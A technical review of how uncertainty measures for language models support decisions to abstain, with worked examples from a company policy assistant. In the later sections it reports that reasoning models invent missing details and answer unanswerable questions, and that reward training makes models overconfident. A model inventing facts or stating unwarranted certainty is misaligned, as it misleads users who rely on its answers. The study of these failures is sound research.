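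Many developers instead choose the threshold to meet a target. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, distinguish three versions of the problem: answer as many cases as possible within a limit on selective risk, minimise selective risk at a required coverage, or minimise total loss given a penalty for abstaining. For example, to answer 80% of questions, a developer sets the threshold at the 20th percentile of confidence on held-out cases.

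The choice between these versions can matter even when the measure is exact. For the evenly spread drafts, a target of 80% coverage gives an average loss of 2.1, because the controller sends out drafts with error probabilities of up to 0.40. A 5% limit on selective risk also gives 2.1, because the controller declines every draft with an error probability above 0.10. Minimising the loss directly puts the threshold at 0.25 and gives an average loss of 1.875.

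### Calibration defined by decisions

Some newer definitions of calibration count only the errors that change a decision. Hu and Wu (2024) give an example in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*. The forecast chance of rain is 40% on half of the days and 60% on the rest, but it rains on 20% of the days in the first group and 80% in the second. The expected calibration error is 0.2. Yet someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% loses nothing, because corrected forecasts would lead to the same choices.

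The opposite can happen when the errors lie close to the threshold. The two measures below both have an expected calibration error of 0.10, and each reports its two values equally often. The controller declines when the reported error probability exceeds 0.25.

| | Reported error probabilities | True error probabilities | Average loss from miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| First measure | 0.05 and 0.40 | 0.15 and 0.50 | 0 |
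| Second measure | 0.20 and 0.30 | 0.30 and 0.20 | 0.5 |

Hu and Wu define the calibration decision loss (CDL) as the most that any decision-maker could gain from replacing each reported probability with the observed frequency. The maximum runs over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1, however many actions they involve. A CDL near zero therefore protects every such decision-maker who acts on the reported probabilities, whatever their threshold. Hu and Wu also prove that it is never more than twice the expected calibration error (ECE) and never less than its square:

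ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

The policy assistant's losses range from 0 to 10, so the upper limit has to be multiplied by 10. An expected calibration error of 0.10 then guarantees only that miscalibration adds at most 2.0 to the average loss. This is a weak guarantee, because declining every question gives an average loss of 2.5. To guarantee an added loss of at most 0.1 this way, the calibration error would have to be 0.005 or less.

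CDL compares a measure only with a recalibrated version of itself. The constant forecast of 0.25 has a CDL of zero but leads to a regret of 0.625 for the evenly spread drafts. CDL therefore bounds the regret from taking inaccurate numbers at face value, but not the regret from information that the measure leaves out.

Computing CDL on past cases also cannot give a reliable estimate of it. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers perfectly calibrated predictions spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In a finite sample, each predicted value almost certainly occurs only once, so its observed frequency is 0 or 1, and replacing the predictions with these frequencies appears to bring a large gain. The computed CDL is therefore at least 1/9 however large the sample, although the true value is zero.

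Bairaktari and colleagues avoid this by changing how the controller uses the predictions. If it first rounds each probability to one of a few values, each value occurs often enough to compare with an observed frequency. A simple version would use about ten values for 1,000 past drafts. Their own measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, also limits the loss for every decision with bounded payoffs, and its estimation error shrinks at a nearly optimal rate as the sample grows. The guarantee applies only if the controller uses the predictions in the prescribed way.

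Zhao and colleagues start from a chosen set of decisions instead. They call a predictor decision-calibrated for a set of loss functions if

expected loss calculated from the predictions = expected loss in reality

for every loss function in the set and every decision rule that is best for some loss in the set. This provides two guarantees. A decision-maker whose losses are in the set can't do better by switching to a rule designed for other losses in it, and can calculate the average loss in advance.

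Confidence calibration, which requires a model's highest class probability to match its accuracy, is equivalent to decision calibration for abstention problems in which the loss is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer and any fixed amount between 0 and 1 for a refusal. The policy assistant's losses have this form once divided by 10. If its confidence is calibrated, no confidence threshold will give a lower average loss than 0.75, and the organisation can predict its losses correctly. The constant forecast also meets this definition, because the guarantee only compares rules that use the same forecast.

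The second guarantee can matter more than the first. In the previous section, an update that shrank the reported error probabilities raised the average loss by only 0.1, to 1.975. But an organisation that calculated its expected loss from those probabilities would have planned for a loss of 1.625.

Confidence calibration is not enough when some errors are worse than others. Suppose telling staff that a purchase is permitted carries a loss of 10 if the policy forbids it, but only 2 if it needs approval. A confidence of 0.70 in "permitted" leaves 0.30 for the other labels, so the expected loss could range from 0.6 to 3.0. The controller needs the correct division of that 0.30, which calibrating the highest probability doesn't ensure.

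Calibrating the whole distribution of labels would work for every loss function, but the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of labels. Zhao and colleagues show that it grows only polynomially if the decision-maker chooses among a limited number of actions. In their tests on images of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a recalibration method led to better decisions than existing methods. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient. Neither the data requirement nor the computation is likely to matter much for an assistant with three labels and two actions.

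### Scores that average over thresholds

Proper scoring rules give the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, and they reflect both calibration and how well the forecasts separate cases. The Brier score, one such rule, is the squared difference between the reported probability p and the outcome, here 1 for a wrong draft and 0 for a right one. It is an average over abstention problems with different penalties for refusing.

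Suppose a wrong answer incurs a loss of 1 and a refusal a loss of t, so the controller declines when p, the estimated probability that the draft is wrong, is above t. Its loss exceeds that of a controller given the outcome in advance by 1 − t when it sends a wrong draft and by t when it declines a right one.

- If the draft is wrong, the controller sends it for every t above p. Adding up 1 − t over those values gives (1 − p)²/2.
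- If the draft is right, the controller declines it for every t below p. Adding up t over those values gives p²/2.

Both results are half the squared difference, so the Brier score is twice the average excess loss when every refusal cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, also averages excess loss over these costs, but it weights each cost t by 1/(t(1 − t)), so costs near 0 or 1 count for much more.

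In 1989, the statistician Mark Schervish described proper scores for yes/no outcomes as weighted mixtures of threshold decisions. Hu and Wu use a similar result, which they credit to earlier work. Under that result, any decision with bounded payoffs is a weighted mixture of simple tasks, each with a single threshold.

An organisation that knows its loss from a refusal faces only one of the decision problems in the mixture, and the measure with the better average can be the wrong one for that problem. Suppose half of the drafts have an error probability of 0.20 and half have 0.30. Measure M exaggerates the difference and reports 0.05 and 0.45, while measure N reports 0.24 for every draft. N has the better Brier score (0.19 against 0.21) and a much lower calibration error (0.01 against 0.15). But if the loss from each refusal is 2.5, a controller using M takes the right step for every draft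 and has an average loss of 2.25, while one using N sends everything and has an average loss of 2.5. If the loss from each refusal is only 1, the controller should decline every draft. With N it does, for the lowest possible average loss of 1.0, but with M it still sends the drafts marked 0.05, for an average loss of 1.5.

Traub and colleagues object to using proper scores to compare abstention methods because these scores mix calibration with ranking. These scores also can't be applied to measures that aren't derived from the classifier's own output. The objection to mixing the two makes sense if developers will choose a new threshold for each measure. But if the controller compares the reported probability directly with the refusal cost, calibration affects its decisions and should count.

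### Matching the measure to the loss

The previous section showed that entropy can put requests in the wrong order for abstention even when the model's probabilities are accurate. The two requests below, with five possible labels, differ more in error probability:

| Label probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Expected Brier loss | Error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
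| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.77 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

If the controller can decline only one of the two requests and uses entropy to choose, it declines the second and answers the first, which has a 50% chance of error. If it used error probability, it would answer the second instead, which has a 40% chance of error. But entropy is the right measure for log loss, because it equals the expected log loss of an accurate prediction. The second request has the higher expected log loss, and also the higher expected Brier loss when that loss is summed over all labels.

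Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) generalise this point in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*. They start from several plausible predictions for each case, such as those of an ensemble, and choose a loss. Total uncertainty is the expected loss of the average prediction if any of the individual predictions might be the true distribution. It divides into reducible and irreducible parts as before, and the log loss gives the entropy decomposition from the first section. With the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, total uncertainty is 1 minus the highest averaged class probability.

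Their main proposition is that the best order for keeping cases is from lowest to highest expected loss, using the same loss that is used to judge the system. The criterion is AURC generalized to any loss. It gives the first case kept the largest weight and each later case a smaller one, so the total is lowest when the largest weights fall on the smallest expected losses. The weights in AUGRC also decrease, so the same order is best for that metric too.

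Developers should therefore rank cases by total uncertainty, calculated with the same loss they use to judge the system. Hofman and colleagues tested this with a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) on CoverType, a dataset for predicting forest type from map data. They calculated total uncertainty with each of three losses and judged the results by the same three losses. The table gives the mean area under the loss curve over three runs, with standard deviations. Lower is better.

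| Loss used for judging | Log-based measure (entropy) | Brier-based measure | Zero-one-based measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.916 ± 0.021 | 0.915 ± 0.018 | 0.942 ± 0.017 |
| Brier | 0.368 ± 0.008 | 0.358 ± 0.005 | 0.356 ± 0.005 |
| Zero-one | 0.234 ± 0.003 | 0.217 ± 0.003 | 0.204 ± 0.004 |

The matched measure is clearly best only for the zero-one loss, where entropy gives an area about 15% larger. In the other two rows, a mismatched measure does as well as the matched one, within the variation between runs. On a second dataset, Poker Hand, the zero-one-based measure again had the lowest area for the zero-one loss (0.156, compared with 0.171 for entropy), but both figures have a standard deviation of 0.015. The experiments therefore support the rule most strongly for error rates, the usual concern in abstention, and only weakly for the other losses.

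Using the wrong component of uncertainty hurt performance more on Poker Hand. When scored by zero-one loss, the zero-one-based measure had an area of 0.156 with total uncertainty, 0.193 with reducible uncertainty alone and 0.236 with irreducible uncertainty alone. This fits the rule for abstaining, since a wrong answer is equally bad whether or not better knowledge could have prevented it.

With only two labels, all three measures of total uncertainty put cases in the same order, as entropy and error probability did in the previous section. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025), an earlier version of the work, notes that the measures can also differ little when most of the probability falls on two labels. On CIFAR-10, the two most likely labels had an average combined probability of 0.989, and the measures behaved much alike. A developer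 who compares measures on such data may wrongly conclude that the choice never matters. The measures' values may still differ, so each needs its own threshold.

The proposition assumes that the estimated expected losses are accurate, and Hofman and colleagues warn that poor estimates make the ranking less accurate. They leave cost-sensitive problems, such as those where some wrong answers are worse than others, to future work. The proof covers any ranking by expected loss, so the same reasoning suggests ranking cases in these problems by expected cost.

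Other decisions call for different measures. In active learning, for example, a system chooses which unlabelled examples people should label next. Hofman and colleagues compared uncertainty measures for this task on images of handwritten digits, clothing and medical samples. On the digits, the model started with 100 labelled examples and requested 100 more in each of 50 rounds. Choosing examples by reducible uncertainty based on the zero-one loss took the fewest labels to reach a given accuracy on these datasets.

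Hofman and colleagues suggest that the zero-one measure of reducible uncertainty works well because it is positive only when plausible predictions disagree about the most likely label. If one network gives "permitted" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, the entropy-based measure is 0.09 bits, but the zero-one measure is 0. Both networks choose the same label, so a person's label is less likely to change the model's answer.

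### Ambiguous and novel inputs

A system may decline a case because it lies close to the boundary between two answers, as when two policy documents contradict each other. Ruggieri and Pugnana call this ambiguity rejection. They use the term novelty rejection when a system declines a case because it is far from the training examples, such as a question about a newly acquired company with its own rules.

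A measure designed for ambiguity can miss novel cases. Many classifiers become more confident as an input moves away from the decision boundary, and an input that resembles none of the training examples may be far from it. The controller would then answer with high confidence. Novelty rejection instead estimates how common such inputs were in the training data, or checks whether a network trained to reproduce familiar inputs can reproduce the new one. In one medical system that Ruggieri and Pugnana describe, a detector of unusual cases withholds predictions for patients younger than those in the training data.

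Hofman and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested how well reducible uncertainty separated familiar pictures from those in other datasets. AUROC here is the probability that an unfamiliar picture gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one. The results for an ensemble of five networks were as follows:

| Source of unfamiliar pictures | Log-based | Brier-based | Zero-one-based |
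|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

The log-based measure, also known as mutual information, was best in all three cases, and also with two other ways of estimating uncertainty. The differences were sometimes much larger. With a classifier trained on ImageNet and house numbers as the unfamiliar pictures, the log-based measure scored 0.969 and the Brier-based one 0.580 under one estimation method. Hofman and colleagues caution that the result may depend on the kind of unfamiliar input.

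Log-based reducible uncertainty, the measure that did best at detecting novelty, was the worst of nine measures for abstention on CoverType. Judged by zero-one loss, its area was 0.276, while the best measure's was 0.204 (lower is better). The novelty detection and abstention results came from different models and data, so they aren't directly comparable, but they show that a high score for novelty detection is little evidence that a measure suits abstention.

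Unfamiliarity matters for abstention only as far as it raises the expected loss. If the policy assistant gets 15% of unfamiliar questions wrong, it should still answer them, because declining is better only when the error rate is above 25%. If it gets 40% wrong, it should decline them even when the model is confident. A developer needs to know the error rate on the cases that the novelty detector flags, and the detector's AUROC doesn't provide it.

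### When abstention makes one group worse off

Every score so far averages over all cases, so it can hide a group for which the measure works badly. Imagine that the policy assistant receives 900 questions about employees and 100 about contractors. For contractors, the search step often returns the rule for employees, and the model is then confidently wrong. The controller declines the least confident drafts, with these results:

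| | Employees | Contractors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Error rate without abstention | 10% | 20% | 11% |
| Coverage with abstention | 89% | 50% | 85% |
| Selective risk with abstention | 2% | 24% | 3.3% |
| Average loss without abstention | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| Average loss with abstention | 0.46 | 2.45 | 0.66 |

Overall, the measure looks good. The controller holds back about 75% of the wrong drafts and only 8% of the right ones, and the average loss falls by 40%. But questions about contractors get fewer answers, and those answers are more often wrong. The average loss on these questions rises by more than a fifth.

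Abstention raises a group's error rate among answered questions whenever the controller declines a smaller share of the group's wrong drafts than of its right ones. Here, it declines 40% of the wrong drafts about contractors and 52.5% of the right ones. The gap between two groups' error rates can also widen when both rates fall. If the rate fell from 10% to 2% for employees and from 20% to 15% for contractors, the gap would grow from 10 to 13 percentage points.

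Calibration over all questions doesn't prevent this, because a measure can overstate the risk for one group and understate it for another. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee is limited in the same way, since it holds on average over the population and only for decision rules that use nothing about the input except the prediction. They suggest going further with multicalibration, which requires calibration within many overlapping groups. Even if the measure gave the exact error probability for every draft, contractors would get more refusals if their questions were harder to answer. Each refusal would be the better step for that question, but the organisation would still have to decide whether to accept the difference in service.

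## How well do the uncertainty signals of language models fit the decisions made with them?

The calculations so far assumed that a controller has access to the probability that a draft is wrong. A language model that writes free text doesn't supply that number, so developers use other quantities instead. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish four points in a model's computation where a developer can measure uncertainty: the updates that each component adds to a running internal state, that state itself, the probabilities of the next token, and the meanings of finished answers. Probes use the first two. Stated confidence doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because the model writes it as more text.

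| Signal | Where it comes from | What it is uncertainty about | Decision it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The probability of each token, given the text before it | Which words come next | Declining, when a question has one short answer |
| Semantic entropy | Several sampled answers, grouped by meaning | Which answer another sample would give | Declining, when errors vary between samples |
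| Stated confidence | A figure the model writes on request | Whatever the prompt asks about, if training made the figure track it | Declining, after a test on similar cases |
| Probe | A predictor fitted to internal activations | Whatever the training labels recorded | The decision those labels describe |

The model computes each of the four readings from the one before it, so an earlier reading contains at least as much information, in Blackwell's sense, as a later one. A developer may still learn less from the earlier reading, because ten finished answers are easier to interpret than a vector of activations. Liang and colleagues show how the readings can differ in a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. On a mathematics question, its sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, so their meanings indicated little uncertainty, but its internal state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.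 On an opinion question, its token probabilities were spread over many phrasings of the same view. These two cases were chosen as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often the readings differ.

### Token probability

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities:

p(answer) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1}),

with every term also depending on the question. Suppose a draft from the policy assistant has 20 tokens, 19 with a probability of 0.99 and one with 0.55. The product is 0.45 and the (geometric) average per token is 0.96. If the doubtful token is the "not" in "contractors may not order laptops", the answer itself is in doubt. If it is "allowed", where the model might have written "permitted", only the wording is. Both drafts get the same score, so any threshold releases both or stops both.

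Averaging also dilutes the doubt with unrelated tokens. If the model pads the same ruling out to 100 tokens, and the other 99 each have a probability of 0.99, the average rises to 0.98 although the ruling is no more certain. The product has the opposite fault, because it falls with every extra token. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.99 each give a product of 0.61, however sound the answer is.

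Length can also distort the tests that developers use to choose a measure. Suppose 100 drafts are all correct, but half have 5 tokens and half have 50. A marking script that requires an exact match with a short reference answer marks the long ones wrong. Because the long drafts also have lower sequence probability, that measure separates "right" from "wrong" with a perfect AUROC of 1, even though none of the drafts contains an error. Liang and colleagues, citing work by Santilli and others, note that papers often don't state their criterion for correctness, and that researchers compare results based on exact match with results based on equivalence of meaning as if they were the same.

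### Semantic entropy and consistent errors

Semantic entropy deals with the wording problem. The version that Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024 groups two answers together when each implies the other. Other versions use a language model to judge whether the answers match, or compare numerical representations of the two texts. The choice can matter for the policy assistant. The two-way test separates "yes, with approval" from "yes" because the first implies the second but not the reverse. A looser similarity test might merge them, and the entropy would then not reflect a real disagreement about whether approval is needed.

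The remaining uncertainty is about which answer the model would give if asked again. This helps detect errors when the model is guessing, because guesses tend to vary, but it can't detect a mistake the model makes every time. For example, when the search step returns the employee rule for a contractor question, as in the previous section, all ten sampled answers may be "permitted". The semantic entropy is then 0, although the answers are wrong, because they are all faithful to the same retrieved passage.

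*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term control mismatch for an intervention aimed at the wrong kind of error. Its example is extra sampling, which may reduce random variation but leave a shared systematic error unchanged. A controller that treats agreement between samples as knowledge will be most confident on questions where the samples share such an error. Checking the passage against the question, or searching again, is more likely to catch the error.

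Agreement is an even weaker guide when the assistant can act as well as answer. Suppose it can cancel purchase orders and there is a 2% chance that it has picked the wrong one. If a wrong answer to a question causes a loss of 10 and a wrong cancellation causes a loss of 1,000, the same 2% chance of error means an expected loss of 0.2 for the answer and 20 for the cancellation. The assistant may also pick the right order when the person asking has no authority to cancel it, and even an accurate estimate of correctness would not detect that.

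### Stated confidence

A model's stated confidence need not match the token probabilities of its answer, so stated confidence is useful only if training happened to make it informative.

The fit varies widely between models. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models. They rejected up to 75% of answers, starting with the most uncertain, and tracked the quality of the rest. Their score, the prediction rejection ratio, is 0 for random rejection and 1 for a perfect ordering, and like AUGRC it averages over thresholds. On questions with one right answer, stated confidence scored 0.855 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.427 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.437 for Gemma-3-12B. A developer who relied on the five-model average of 0.611 would greatly underestimate how well stated confidence works for GPT-4.1 and overestimate it for the other two.

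*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests newer models on estimating the probabilities of outcomes. It uses simulations of peer review, credit risk and audits for secretly passed information. Hidden factors determine each outcome, and a short memo reveals only some of them, so the exact probability given the memo can be calculated. One memo describes a healthcare company with strong cash flow and limited access to refinancing in a contracting economy. The company's true probability of default within a year is 0.123.

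For every test case, Dai and colleagues gave each of 16 models 25 example memos with known outcomes, then measured how far the models' reported probabilities were from the true ones. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest on peer review and Sonnet 5.5 on the other two tasks. Some cheaper models also did well. Most of the models that no other model beat on both price and accuracy were what the paper calls decision models, as distinct from general text generators.

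A controller could use such a figure directly for a yes/no forecast, because a 0.123 chance of default is also the chance that "no default" is wrong. But in that task, the memo and the examples contain all the relevant evidence. When a staff member asks the policy assistant how sure it is about a rule, the figure has to reflect the chance that the model misremembered or misread something, and a good result on the memos doesn't show that it will.

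### Questions with several right answers, and unclear questions

Most tests of these signals use trivia questions with one right answer, where uncertainty usually means the model lacks the fact. Goloburda and colleagues built 539 sets of three related questions to compare this case with two others. The first question in each set has a single answer. The second accepts any of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out context, so the right response is to ask for it. A separate model, GPT-5, graded the responses. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio, averaged over the five models.

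| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 measures performed worse in every other setting than in the first. Semantic entropy was at most slightly better than plain sequence probability in every column, which is surprising given how much more computation it needs. This may be because short factual answers leave little room for rewording. Answer lengths were similar across the three kinds of question, so length doesn't explain the drops. The test didn't include probes or reasoning models (models trained to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering).

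The losses come from errors in opposite directions. The measures overstate the risk when a question has several right answers. If a staff member asks for the name of an approved supplier and there are eight, a model that picks evenly among them has a semantic entropy of 3 bits and is never wrong. The doubtful ruling from the first section, with seven samples for "permitted" and three for "forbidden", has an entropy of 0.88 bits. If those frequencies match each answer's chance of being right, "permitted" is wrong 30% of the time. A controller that declines to answer above 1 bit would therefore refuse the supplier question and answer the one about the ruling.

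The measures understate the risk when questions are ambiguous. The models almost never asked for clarification, but chose one reading and answered it consistently. On Gemma-3-12B, the uncertainty scores for these answers were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. In the laptop example, every sample may assume that the laptop is for an employee, which gives an entropy of 0 even though 30% of the people asking mean a contractor.

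The assistant should name a supplier in one of these cases, ask whose laptop it is in another, and decline or look further in the third, where it lacks the rule. One score can't pick among these steps, for the same reason that one error probability couldn't separate questions A, B and C. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding a separate estimate of ambiguity improved error prediction with every model, measure and dataset it tried. Its method needs training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear, which many organisations won't have.

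*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) describes a system that generates several clarified versions of a question, answers each, and treats disagreement between the answers as a sign that the original question was ambiguous. In the laptop example, answers of "permitted" for an employee and "forbidden" for a contractor would reveal the ambiguity that plain resampling missed.

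*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that answers can be redundant or misleading as evidence of ambiguity, and estimates ambiguity from the plausible readings of the question alone. This avoids answering every version, which matters in settings such as medical question answering, where *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) points to limits on response time. It also keeps gaps in the model's knowledge from hiding ambiguity. If the model has the contractor rule wrong and answers "permitted" to both versions, the matching answers make the question look unambiguous.

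To decide whether to ask a clarifying question, a controller needs to know both that the user's question has several readings and that the right answer differs between them. If the policy treated both kinds of laptop alike, the question would still have two readings, but the user's reply would not change the answer. Each method identifies one of these two conditions more reliably than the other.

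### Why the answer distribution can't settle the matter

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain mathematically why these signals do well on trivia and badly elsewhere. Let p* be the true distribution over answers and p the model's. They split the total uncertainty, measured as cross-entropy, into two parts:

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

The first part, the entropy of the true distribution, is irreducible. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one, and better knowledge could remove it.

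When there is only one right answer, the irreducible part is 0 and the reducible part is −log p(right answer). High entropy then guarantees a large reducible part. For instance, if there are two possible answers and the entropy is 0.88 bits, neither answer has a probability above 0.70, so the reducible part is at least 0.51 bits. Low entropy makes a small reducible part likely if the model is accurate on average, but the model can still be confidently wrong on a given question.

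When a question has several right answers, even the guarantee for high entropy no longer holds. Tomov and colleagues prove that for any predicted distribution over K answers, one possible true distribution matches it exactly, and another makes the reducible part of the uncertainty at least log K. No formula applied to the prediction alone can distinguish these cases. Ensembles don't solve this, because networks that each confidently predict a different answer may average out to the true distribution.

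To test this, they estimated the true answer distributions for 468 questions from one dataset and 2,553 from another by counting how often each fact appears in English Wikipedia. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the estimate was 35% heat, 36% fuel and 29% oxygen. The table shows how often each signal ranked the one with more reducible uncertainty higher, of two questions. Results are given as a range over six models, and chance is 0.5.

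| Signal | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA* (several) | AmbigQA* (several) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Two-layer probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

On the most ambiguous questions, several of the signals ranked cases worse than chance.

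How much this matters for abstention depends on what counts as an error. Suppose a model is asked to name one part of the fire triangle and answers "oxygen" 98% of the time, and "heat" or "fuel" 1% each. It is always right, but its reducible uncertainty by this definition is about 2.2 nats (3.1 bits), because its answers don't match the Wikipedia frequencies. If any correct answer is acceptable, there is no reason to abstain. The near-chance figures therefore show that these signals don't reliably measure the gap between the two distributions, but they don't directly show that the signals lead to bad refusals. The experiment by Goloburda and colleagues is closer to the decision to abstain, and there the signals got worse but didn't fall to near chance.

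### Probes on internal activations

To build a probe, a developer runs the model on questions with known outcomes, saves the activations h at some layer, and fits a predictor, often a linear one with the score w·h + b. The score estimates whatever the labels record, such as whether an answer is correct or whether a problem is solvable. A developer who trains a probe on solvability labels therefore has no grounds to expect that a controller using it will catch factual errors.

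The probes in the table above predict reducible uncertainty from the activations at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. They take little compute because they need no sampled answers. On TriviaQA, the linear probe scored lower than semantic entropy on five of the six models, sometimes by more than 0.2. On MAQA*, it scored higher on all six, by 0.04 to 0.07, though both methods were close to chance. On AmbigQA*, the two-layer probe scored higher than semantic entropy on the three instruction-tuned models, by 0.01 to 0.05, and the same or lower on the other three.

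The poor results on TriviaQA are compatible with the point that internal states contain at least as much information as the answers, because that point concerns everything inside the model. A probe usually uses one vector from one layer, while the answer also depends on states at other positions. A simple predictor may also miss information in that vector.

These comparisons measure ranking, so they don't show whether using a probe leads to better refusals. A test of that would compare average losses on new drafts, with each signal at its own threshold and the compute for semantic entropy's ten sampled answers counted in its loss. A probe could have the lower average loss despite a slightly worse ranking, because it uses so little compute. The drop from TriviaQA to the ambiguous datasets also doesn't show whether probes transfer between tasks, because the target changes along with the questions.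 A transfer test could involve fitting a probe on travel questions, then applying it to purchasing questions without refitting it or moving its threshold. Without such a test for the task at hand, it is safest to assume that a probe works only on cases like those it was fitted to.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that the internal states of reasoning models reflect whether a problem is solvable, yet the models go on to answer unsolvable ones. This finding alone can't establish that the models err "knowingly", as the title claims. The probe may pick up a surface feature that correlates with unsolvable problems, such as a missing number, and the model may not use that feature when generating an answer. A stronger test is to shift the activations along the probe's direction and see whether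 the model refuses more often while its other behaviour stays the same.

Whether the model itself must use the uncertainty signal depends on who makes the decision. If separate code reads the probe and stops the draft, the signal only needs to predict errors, and the model may ignore it. If the organisation relies on the model to write "I don't know", the signal has to influence what the model writes. Developers can also build the connection between signal and decision themselves. In *Agentic Control in Variational Language Models*, Ruffenach (2026) gave a small network random internal units, so that repeated passes over one input give different predictions. A controller uses the resulting entropy and disagreement to choose between answering, computing further, retrieving support and abstaining. Ruffenach reports that the gain in quality outweighed the extra processing, but the task was predicting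 the next token in short stories, with 1% of one dataset. The study demonstrates a design but provides little evidence about large models.

### Whether models decline unanswerable questions

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether models themselves decline to answer unanswerable questions. They combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 such questions, which involve unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, matters of opinion or missing details. One question asks how much Prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kg but doesn't state the dog's weight. They made some mathematics and science problems unanswerable by deleting the background and keeping only the final question. Their main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model did not give a definite answer.

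Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a medical set with missing details. Larger Llama models did hardly any better than small ones. More accurate models abstained better on the shortened arithmetic problems but worse on questions about events after the training data ended. A model's accuracy on answerable questions is therefore a poor guide to whether it will detect an unanswerable one.

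The models, which include GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3, date from 2024 and early 2025, so these levels may not apply to current systems. A small language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so modest differences could be due to judging errors.

The comparisons between related models are more durable. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. When a problem lacked a necessary detail, they often invented one and then solved the problem. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention recall stayed flat on one set of unanswerable problems and fell on another. Results for o1 were mixed.

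The models' written reasoning often expressed doubt even when the final answer was definite. But when the judge also read the reasoning, it counted more answerable questions as abstentions, especially for s1.1, whose developers trained it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. If a model expresses doubt on almost every question, a controller can't use that doubt to identify the questions to decline. A plain instruction describing when not to answer worked better, raising recall without a significant loss of precision.

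### What reinforcement learning changes

The two reasoning models learned largely by imitating worked solutions from other models, so their results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Tülu 3, an openly documented series of models, allows a closer look because its developers released a version after each training stage. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention generally improved through the first two stages, which used example responses and human preferences, except on questions with missing context. It fell after the final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

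They suspect the reward is responsible, and Chow's rule shows why that is plausible. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a refusal scores the same as an error. The rule then sets the threshold on the error probability at 1, so the best policy is never to decline. Training with this reward teaches the model a refusal policy suited to an organisation that considers "I don't know" as bad as a false answer. The policy assistant's losses of 10 for an error and 2.5 for declining would correspond to a reward of 0.75 for declining.

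However, a model's calibration can change separately from its abstention behaviour. The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The model's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but much less closely after post-training, which included reinforcement learning and other steps.

A small calculation shows how the reward alone could have this effect. Take a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, where "permitted" is right 70% of the time and "forbidden" 30%. Before training, the model gives the answers in those proportions, so its probabilities are calibrated. Maximising the average reward would mean answering "permitted" every time. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, and with a penalty of weight β the best new probabilities are

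new probability ∝ old probability × exp(average reward / β).

With β = 0.2, the model's probability of answering "permitted" rises from 70% to about 95%, although that answer is still right only 70% of the time. Accuracy improves because the model gives the likelier answer more often, but calibration worsens.

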